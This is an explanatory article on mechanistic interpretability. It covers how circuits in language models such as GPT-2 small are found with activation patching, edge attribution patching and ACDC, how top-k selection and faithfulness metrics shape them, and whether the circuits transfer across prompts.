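# Whether circuits found in mechanistic interpretability transfer across prompts

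## What a circuit is and how one is found

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of their work on language models looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of the network's parts that researchers think produces one particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or completing a sentence with the right name. To test this, they switch off the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, they can study a few dozen parts instead of the whole model.

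Researchers find a circuit by running the model on a set of prompts, usually short sentences that follow a pattern. They often describe the circuit as the way the model does the task in general, but they disagree about how far that description holds for other kinds of prompts.

### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of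 coming next.

Later circuit research builds on the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and every attention head and MLP block reads from it and adds its output back. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Because the heads and blocks only add to it, a researcher can split its contents at any point into the initial vector and the output of each earlier head and block.

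That property lets researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, normally attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to a later one and represents the part of the later component's input that the earlier one wrote. Each component can read what every earlier one has written, so edges far outnumber components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across 12 layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. That total includes three inputs for each head. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies. With one input per head, the same model has about 11,600 edges.

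A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The choice of nodes is a convention, and some researchers use single neurons or learned features instead of whole heads.

### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has become the most replicated in circuit discovery, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper presenting a software toolkit for such research.

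The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Averaged over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

All those prompts came from 15 templates. A typical one is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", and several others differ from it in little more than the opening word. Wang and colleagues filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, all single tokens. They used each template in two orders, with the subject first (BABA) or the indirect object first (ABBA). The prompts therefore varied little. In each one, two people appear together, and then one gives something to the other or, in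 two templates, says something.

### Activation patching

An activation is the vector that a component puts out on a given prompt. Activation patching means overwriting an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, and watching what happens to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. It needs two prompts that are alike except for the detail under study. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues pair the clean prompt above with a corrupted prompt in which a third name, such as "Sally", replaces the second "John". No name now occurs twice, and the model rates "Mary" and "John" as roughly equally likely. The experiment then takes three runs:

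1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher records the logit difference, say 3.5.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher saves the activation of every component. The logit difference is now close to zero.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. Everything after that component recomputes from the altered value.

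If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0 in the patched run, the component carried information about which name was repeated. If it stays at 3.5, either the component carried no such information or another component compensated for its loss. Repeating the third run for each component in turn shows which ones matter.

Overwriting a component's whole output changes what every later component receives. Researchers can instead patch a single edge, so that only one later component receives the altered value. This separates a direct influence from one that travels through other parts of the model.

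The result also depends on the direction of patching. The steps above use noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether a component is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that the two can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one removes the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

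The choice of corrupted prompt also affects what patching can detect. Changing "Mary" to "Alice" shows where the model represents the identity of a name. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones is a broader change, suited to finding every component that takes part. A component that only signals that some name should come next behaves the same on the original and corrupted prompts, so patching between them will miss it.

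### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers test a whole circuit by overwriting all the activations outside it at once. Overwriting an activation to remove the information it carries is called ablation, and researchers can choose from several kinds of replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. This is simple, but zero is not a special value inside the model, and later components may depend on the activation having roughly its usual size. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt, normally the corrupted one, so it is the same as activation patching.

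Every IOI prompt repeats one of the names, so mean ablation using an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit has to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts that used the same templates with three unrelated names. They also averaged each template separately, because a word in a given position can be a verb in one template and a noun in another. An ablated head can still pass on that a name belongs in some position, but not which name or whether it has occurred before.

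The choice of ablation thus partly determines what task the circuit has to do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, draw this conclusion for IOI: zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation suits one who wants only the choice between names. They show that the correct set of edges can depend on the ablation even when the model's program is known. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries nothing useful except the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which preserves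 it.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They used a form of patching that follows direct routes from one head to a chosen target, first to find the heads that act on the logits themselves, then the heads that feed those, and so on. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. Counting each head separately at each token position, this is 1.1% of the total. They argued that the heads carry out an algorithm of three steps:

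1. Identify all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that a repetition has occurred, and where. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) are active at the last word of the prompt. They read this signal and make the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

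Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together provide a second way to detect the repetition. A Previous Token Head records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before, and an Induction Head at the second "John" finds that record. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they named this last class Backup Name Mover Heads.

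The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Position matters more. In a simple additive fit to the logit difference, the position signal had a weight of 2.31 and the identity signal 0.99. This gives some reason to question whether the circuit works the same way on sentences that arrange their names differently.

The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running, and they found that when they ablated every MLP block after the first, the model could not do the task. They also did much of the work by hand. Later methods automate the search by giving every edge or component an importance score and cutting those with low scores.

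### Measuring faithfulness

With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the average logit difference on IOI prompts was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The circuit therefore reached 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this kind of agreement between a pruned circuit and the full model faithfulness, and they now usually put it on a scale with two fixed points. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use this formula:

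faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, which for IOI is the average logit difference. G is the full model, so m(G) is the score with nothing ablated. C is the circuit, and m(C) is the score with everything outside it ablated. ∅ is the empty circuit, so m(∅) is the score with every component ablated. The formula gives the fraction of the gap between m(∅) and m(G) that the circuit recovers. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means that it scores the same as the empty circuit.

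With m(G) = 3.56, m(C) = 3.10 and m(∅) = 0, faithfulness is 0.87. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. A circuit that omits components working against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, may favour "Mary" more strongly than the model does. If its logit difference were 4.20, its faithfulness would be 1.18. This is no better than 1, because the aim is to match the model. A negative value means that the circuit scores below the empty baseline. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of −0.50, which favours "John", would have a faithfulness of −0.14.

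The number depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Miller and colleagues reran the IOI test with small changes to the method, reporting the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Resampling ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole nodes. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores. The median was well over 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, which used the edges and token positions Wang and colleagues had specified.

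Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored consistently higher on prompts with the subject first than on those with the indirect object first. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it can become this large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average over the 15 templates, but not on many individual prompts. Some of the variation that matters for transfer is already present in the original set of prompts.

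### Measuring overlap

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. To compare two circuits, researchers usually measure their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

Suppose one circuit consists of edges a, b, c and d, and another of edges b, c, d and e. They share three of the five edges that occur in either circuit, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6, even though each circuit shares three quarters of its edges with the other. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edges in common score 0. The index also drops when circuits differ in size. For example, a circuit of 100 edges that lies wholly inside one of 200 scores only 0.5. Two random selections of 5% of a large model's edges would score about 0.03.

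Hanna and colleagues compared two automated methods for finding circuits and found that one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's, even though both had high node overlap with reference circuits. They concluded that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness directly.

### From one kind of prompt to others

Finding a circuit on one kind of prompt does not by itself justify claims about the model's behaviour on others. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the prompt distributions used to obtain them. Even within one set of prompts, the usual procedure averages importance scores over all of them and returns a single circuit. As Rai, Geva and Yao point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), no step in this procedure tests whether the model processes every example in the same way.

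Researchers have given three answers to the question of whether circuits transfer across prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on prompts with extra mentions of the names, and argued in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that the model reuses a single circuit when the wording changes. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced circuits one prompt at a time and found distinctly different circuits for IOI prompts of different formats. Makou, Niu and colleagues hold in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, so a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism.

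## How top-k selection turns importance scores into a circuit

Most automated methods find a circuit in two stages. The first gives every edge an importance score, and the second uses the scores to decide which edges to keep. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Score every edge on every pair of clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Average each edge's scores over all the pairs.
3. Rank the edges by their averages.
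4. Keep the k edges at the top of the ranking.
5. Remove any kept edge that leads nowhere or has nothing feeding into it.

The result is a task circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that most research has gone into the scores and much less into the later steps. These steps involve several choices, and two researchers who choose differently can get different circuits from the same model and prompts.

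### Edge attribution patching

Scoring edges by patching them one at a time would take 32,491 runs per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all these patches at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), building on Neel Nanda's earlier technique for approximating activation patching.

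EAP relies on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the model's output would change if an activation changed slightly, and standard software computes the gradients for all activations in one backward pass through the model. EAP needs that backward pass and two forward passes, however many edges the model has. For an edge from component u to component v, the formula is:

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

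Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. L is a loss, which is higher when the model does worse. For IOI, it is the negative logit difference. ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products.

Suppose u outputs a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.5. The score is (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = 1.0, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would raise the loss by 1.0, which is the same as lowering the logit difference by 1.0. With this sign convention, a positive score marks an edge that helps the model give the right answer, and a negative score marks one that hinders it. Researchers usually give each edge one score for the whole prompt, but they can also score each token position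 separately.

The prediction is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the measured effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates matched the measured effects weakly (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. For the edges that EAP overestimated most, the loss changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

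### Integrated gradients

EAP fails completely when the loss is flat near the clean activation. The gradient there is zero, so the edge scores zero however much the loss changes further along. Hanna and colleagues developed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with this. It takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one and uses the average:

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (j/m)(x − x′)), for j = 1 to m

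In this formula, x and x′ are the token embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) of the clean and corrupted prompts. Each value of j gives a blend of the two. At j = m the blend is the clean prompt, so with m = 1 the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP.

If the gradients for the same edge at the five points were instead −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.2 and 0, EAP would use only the last and give a score of 0. EAP-IG would use the average, −0.5, and give a score of 1.0.

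As m grows, the sum approaches an integral of the gradient along a straight line between the two prompts. This integral only approximates the effect of patching one edge, because patching leaves activations that don't depend on the edge at their clean values, while a blended prompt can alter every activation in the model at once. In the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real patching, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG did not rank the edges better overall. Its ranking was generally closer to the ranking from real patching only among roughly the top 50 edges. Many circuits contain several hundred edges, so the top-k cutoff often falls where EAP-IG has no clear advantage.

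EAP-IG can also rank two edges in the wrong order for a reason that using more points would not fix. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that it weights every gradient on the path equally, even where the edge's activation is hardly moving. Suppose the loss changes by 4 for each unit of an activation below 0.1, and not at all above that. The activation stays at 0 for the first 90% of the path and then rises steadily to 1. The real change in the loss is 0.4, but EAP-IG gives the edge a score of about 3.6, ranking it above an edge whose score and real effect are both 1. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point. They prove that this preserves the correct order when the output is a sum of separate branches. CEAP's circuits are about as faithful as those from EAP-IG and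 at least as stable when the prompts are resampled.

Better estimates can produce more faithful circuits. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from real patching effects soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those built from EAP and EAP-IG scores levelled off at about 0.6 when the loss was the logit difference. Better estimates would not remove every problem, though, because even real patching tests one edge at a time with the rest of the model intact.

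### How the prompt mix chooses the circuit

An edge's score for a whole task is usually its average effect on the model's performance over the dataset, as defined in *Query Circuits* (2025). Wu and colleagues note that the dataset usually mixes several templates. Templates with more prompts therefore influence the average more.

An invented example with four edges and two templates shows how much this can matter. On every prompt from template A, edge a scores 1.0, b scores 0, and c and d each score 0.6. On every prompt from template B, the scores for the same edges in order are 0, 1.0, 0.6 and −2.4. The researcher builds the circuit from the two edges whose average scores are furthest from zero.

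| Edge | Score on A | Score on B | Average, 80% A | Average, 50% A | Average of absolute values, 80% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| b | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.6 | −2.4 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.96 |
| **Circuit** | | | **a and c** | **c and d** | **a and d** |

If 80% of the prompts come from template A, the circuit consists of edges a and c and omits the two edges that matter most on template B. If the prompts are split equally between the templates, the circuit consists of c and d and omits the edge that matters most on template A. The model and the edges' scores on each prompt are the same in both cases, so the circuits differ only because the proportion of prompts changed.

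The selected circuit depends on p, the share of prompts from template A. The average scores are p for edge a, 1 − p for b, 0.6 for c and 3p − 2.4 for d. The selected edges are a and c when p is above 0.6, c and d when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b and d when it is below 0.4. One researcher using 70% A prompts and another using 30% would find circuits with no edges in common.

The averaging rule also affects which edges are selected. Edge d averages zero in the 80% mix because its effects on the two templates cancel. If the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, d scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.96, the highest of the four edges, and the circuit consists of a and d.

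Published methods differ in when they take the absolute value of the scores. Wu and colleagues average the signed scores and then rank the averages by size. Syed and colleagues describe taking the absolute value for each pair of prompts and then averaging. The first rule fits the usual measure of faithfulness, which compares average logit differences. If the scores are accurate, patching edge d in the 80% mix would lower the logit difference by 0.6 on each A prompt and raise it by 2.4 on each B prompt, leaving the average unchanged. A circuit without d could therefore match the model on average and still be wrong on every prompt. The second rule would keep d, but it discards information about whether an edge helps or hurts.

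### Signed and absolute ranking

Researchers also have to decide how to treat negative scores when they rank the averages. Signed ranking puts the most helpful edges first, so edges with negative scores come last. Absolute ranking ignores the sign, so an edge at −0.9 comes before one at 0.6. In the equal mix above, signed ranking would put c first, a and b tied for second, and d last.

Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute value. They acknowledge that signed ranking would produce circuits that perform better on the task, but it would leave out parts such as the Negative Name Mover Heads in IOI.

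The MIB benchmark uses both rankings because it has two metrics, both computed from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. It is higher when the circuits perform well, so the baseline uses signed ranking for it. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1. It is lower when the circuits match the model, and the baseline uses absolute ranking for it.

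Absolute ranking can select too many harmful edges. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used it to build IOI circuits in a version of GPT-2 small. With the 32 highest-ranked edges, faithfulness was −1.08, far below that of a circuit with no edges. It was still only 0.13 with 128 edges but reached 0.87 with 1,000. Elimadi suggests that edges with negative effects are the likely cause but did not test signed ranking.

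Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise in their entry to a 2025 competition based on MIB. They filled a set proportion of the places with the edges with the highest positive scores, then filled the rest with the remaining edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, this reduced the CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on the validation data. The best proportion differed between models and tasks, so they had to tune it for each model and task.

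They also tried discarding edges whose scores were not consistently positive or negative across repeated samples of the prompts. This improved the CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened the CMD in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The filter can therefore help to find circuits that perform well while making it harder to find circuits that match the model.

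### Keeping the circuit connected

Plain top-k selection chooses each edge by its own score, so the edges it keeps may not connect. Suppose the selection includes an edge from head 5 to the output but no edges into head 5. All of the head's inputs then have their corrupted values, so its output is corrupted too, and the edge carries nothing useful. Similarly, an edge into a head has no effect if no kept edge leads out of that head. Hanna and colleagues remove both kinds of edges. Removing one can disconnect another, so they repeat the process until no such edges remain.

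This can leave a much smaller circuit than the researcher asked for. On subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between words such as "is" and "are", EAP often selected heads without any inputs. None of its top 200 edges survived the pruning. When it selected 1,000 edges, 807 survived, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. EAP had also given a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, and no circuit for this task was very faithful without that edge.

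A greedy search avoids part of the problem. It starts with a circuit that contains only the output. At each step, it considers the edges that lead into components already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with the component that edge comes from. After k steps, the circuit has k edges, all with a path to the output. Some components may have no inputs, so the circuit still needs pruning.

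The greedy search and plain top-k can choose different edges from the same scores. Suppose an edge from head 1 to head 5 scores 0.9, but the only edge out of head 5 scores 0.05. Plain top-k keeps the first edge and may later have to prune it. The greedy search cannot consider the first edge until it has added the second, which may never happen. Hanna and colleagues found that the greedy search gave more faithful circuits overall. Elimadi rebuilt the IOI circuits with a greedy method and found that the area under the faithfulness curve rose by 0.81. With plain top-k, the area had been 0.87 for one model in the study and 0.60 for the other.

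The greedy search makes one local decision at a time, so it may miss a better combination. Nikankin and colleagues replaced it with integer linear programming, which looks for the connected set of at most k edges with the highest total score. The resulting circuits had much higher totals than those from the greedy search but were not much more faithful. The researchers suggest that the scores are the problem, because a circuit with a higher total should be more faithful if the scores measure importance correctly. In the final tests, they combined integer linear programming with the fixed proportion of positive edges for CMD, and with the filter for consistent signs for CPR. Each combination beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases, mostly by small margins.

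Other researchers have changed the scores instead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the organisers' report on the same competition, describes an entry that merged the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG before selecting edges.

### Choosing k

The scores do not determine how many edges to keep. One option is to fix the number in advance, often as a share of all the edges in the model. This makes circuits easy to compare, because the Jaccard index drops when their sizes differ. But a share that is large enough for one task may be too small for another.

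The alternative is to set a target for faithfulness and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) required at least 80% of the full model's performance. They ran a binary search over sizes from a single edge to 5% of the model's edges, halving the range after each test. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% with 1–2% of the edges. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits from individual prompts, they used one size for all of them and chose it so that the average distance from perfect faithfulness was below 0.2.

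Elimadi's results show how far the target can affect a conclusion. The study compared two versions of GPT-2 small that had received the same additional training text. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, in which small changes to the token embeddings made each prediction harder. Both versions chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts. Elimadi then scored the edges with EAP-IG, ranked them by absolute value, and recorded the first circuit size that reached each target:

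| Faithfulness target | Edges needed, ordinary training | Edges needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

With a target of 70%, a researcher would conclude that ordinary training gives the smaller circuit. With 85%, the two circuits would appear equal in size, and with 95%, ordinary training would seem to require a circuit eight times as large. Elimadi does not regard a subgraph below 85% as a circuit, which rules out the first conclusion, but the choice between the other two still depends on the target.

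The reason is that faithfulness in the ordinary model hardly changes over a wide range of sizes. It is 0.87 with 1,000 edges, 0.89 with 2,000, 0.90 with 4,000 and 0.91 with 8,000, so a small change in the target produces a large change in size. The exact numbers are uncertain because Elimadi tested only a few sizes, roughly doubling each time, and used a single set of 200 prompts. But the advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other adversarially trained models and in a pair of models trained on different text.

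Adding edges can also make a circuit less faithful. Elimadi tested the ordinary model on the Greater-Than task, in which it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Faithfulness was 0.94 with 2,000 edges, 0.87 with 4,000 and 0.97 with 8,000. A binary search relies on faithfulness never falling as the circuit grows, so in a case like this it could miss the smallest circuit that reaches the target.

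*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes pruning a single prompt's graph with many different settings and recording how often each edge survives, so that the result depends less on any one cut. For example, an edge that remains under 20 of 25 settings has a stability score of 0.8. The edges with a score of 1 form a core that doesn't depend on which of those settings the researcher would have picked, although the researcher still has to choose the range of settings, and that choice affects the core.

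### ACDC

Before EAP, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had introduced a method that works without a ranking. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts with the whole model and removes edges one at a time. It measures the effect of each removal with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The procedure is as follows:

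1. Start at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the edge's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the reduced one, averaged over all the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

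The main difference from top-k is that ACDC tests each edge after it has already removed others. Take two heads that can each supply the right answer alone. A ranking by real patching effects would put both near the bottom, because each covers for the other, and top-k could drop both. ACDC removes the first head's edge because the second still works. When it comes to the second, the divergence rises sharply, and it keeps that edge. (EAP-IG may give both heads some credit, because a blended prompt weakens them at the same time.)

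The resulting circuit contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues worked from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and found one case where the order affected the results.

ACDC is also affected by the prompt mix, because it averages the divergence over all the prompts. But it handles an edge like d in the four-edge example better, because the KL divergence is never negative. If ACDC tested d with the rest of the model intact, the changes on the two templates would add up instead of cancelling.

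The threshold τ takes the place of k and has just as much influence. Makou and colleagues used ACDC on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. For each model, they tried 11 thresholds and chose one by weighing the circuit's size against its performance. The circuit they chose for the 410-million-parameter model had 3,444 edges. The thresholds on either side would have given 5,949 and 2,073.

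ACDC is also slow because it runs the model separately for every edge it tests. In Makou and colleagues' study, a single search took between 80 seconds and three and a half hours, depending on the model. This slowness is the main reason researchers turned to gradient-based scores.

### Top-k and ACDC at equal size

Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC on three tasks for which other researchers had already found circuits by hand. They measured how many of the hand-found edges each method recovered and how many other edges it included by mistake. EAP did better on two tasks and ACDC on the third. They concluded that EAP was better overall, but also found that running ACDC on a circuit that EAP had already reduced could improve the result.

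Makou and colleagues reached a very different result when they tested whether the circuits could do the task. In their task, the model sees five random words, a target word and ten more words. The first five words then appear again, and the model has to produce the target. For each ACDC circuit, they built a circuit of the same size from the edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They kept only the selected edges active and measured how often the circuit gave the right answer:

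| Pythia model | Accuracy of ACDC circuit | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit of equal size | Size at which EAP-IG reaches half the full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.5 times |
| 160 million | 0.92 | 0.15 | 2 times |
| 410 million | 0.96 | 0.09 | 3 times |
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3 times |
| 1.4 billion | 0.88 | 0.02 | 5 times |

In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, and the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. The gap between the two methods was narrower in the smallest model, which often failed at the task even with nothing ablated.

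The two comparisons are compatible because a circuit can overlap heavily with a hand-found circuit without being faithful. In an extreme case from Hanna and colleagues, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-found IOI circuit's components had a faithfulness of zero.

Top-k selection's share of the gap is harder to determine because ACDC differs from EAP-IG in three ways at once: it uses real patching, accounts for the edges it has already removed, and checks the whole circuit's performance as it goes. Makou and colleagues also used plain top-k for EAP-IG and warn that the selected edges may not form a coherent circuit. They did not test EAP-IG with the greedy search, which might have narrowed the gap.

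Before testing whether a circuit transfers, a researcher has to show that it works on the kind of prompts it came from. If an EAP-IG circuit recovers only 2% of the model's accuracy on those prompts, its failure on other prompts is not evidence that the model uses a different mechanism there.

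## What a pruned circuit is taken to explain

A claim about a faithful circuit can be as weak as a description of an experiment on a fixed set of prompts, or as strong as an account of how the model does the task in general. Researchers don't always make clear which they mean. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, for example when researchers reported a patching result and then called the components "the circuit" for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

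### Five claims about a circuit

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it implies about new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour | The behaviour survives when everything else is ablated | Nothing beyond the distribution tested |
| The circuit is necessary for the behaviour | The behaviour fails when the circuit is ablated | Nothing beyond the distribution tested |
| The circuit is minimal | Removing any part of it changes the result | Nothing beyond the distribution tested |
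| Its parts carry out a stated algorithm | Tests of what each part reads and writes | Which changes to a prompt should matter |
| It is the model's one mechanism for the task | Evidence that the model handles every kind of example in the same way, and that no rival circuit explains the behaviour as well | The circuit should stay faithful on all prompts that belong to the task |

Even the claims about a single distribution need held-out prompts, because a circuit may fit the particular prompts that produced it.

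Calling a circuit sufficient or necessary for a behaviour means little unless the circuit is small, because the whole model is both sufficient and necessary for everything it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

A circuit can be sufficient to produce an answer without being necessary, because the model may have another route to the same answer, as the backup heads in IOI show. Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion called completeness, which requires a circuit to contain every component the model uses for the task. Their circuit did better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed their hardest test.

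Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what it computes. To support their three-step algorithm, Wang and colleagues had to examine the heads one class at a time. For the Name Mover Heads, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Causal scrubbing can test a whole algorithm at once. It replaces activations with ones from other prompts that are equivalent under the algorithm, then checks whether the behaviour survives.

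An algorithm, unlike an ablation result, yields predictions about new prompts. The steps for IOI do not use the object or the place, so changing "drink" to "necklace" should not affect which name the model picks. The steps also do not determine an answer when both names occur twice, a case that Nainani and colleagues tested.

A still stronger claim is that a circuit is the model's only mechanism for a behaviour. Ablating parts of the model on one set of prompts cannot establish this, because several circuits may produce the same behaviour and the model may handle other prompts differently.

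### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the first three claims into statistical tests. Their strict versions work as follows:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score above the full model as below it. A circuit fails if the share of prompts on which it scores higher is clearly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
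- **Independence.** The researchers ablate the circuit and run what remains. If the circuit did all the relevant work, the remainder's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score on it.
- **Minimality.** The researchers remove each edge in turn and measure the change in the circuit's score. They compare this with the effect of removing an edge from a random path that they had added to the circuit. A circuit fails if any of its own edges has too small an effect to stand out from the random ones.

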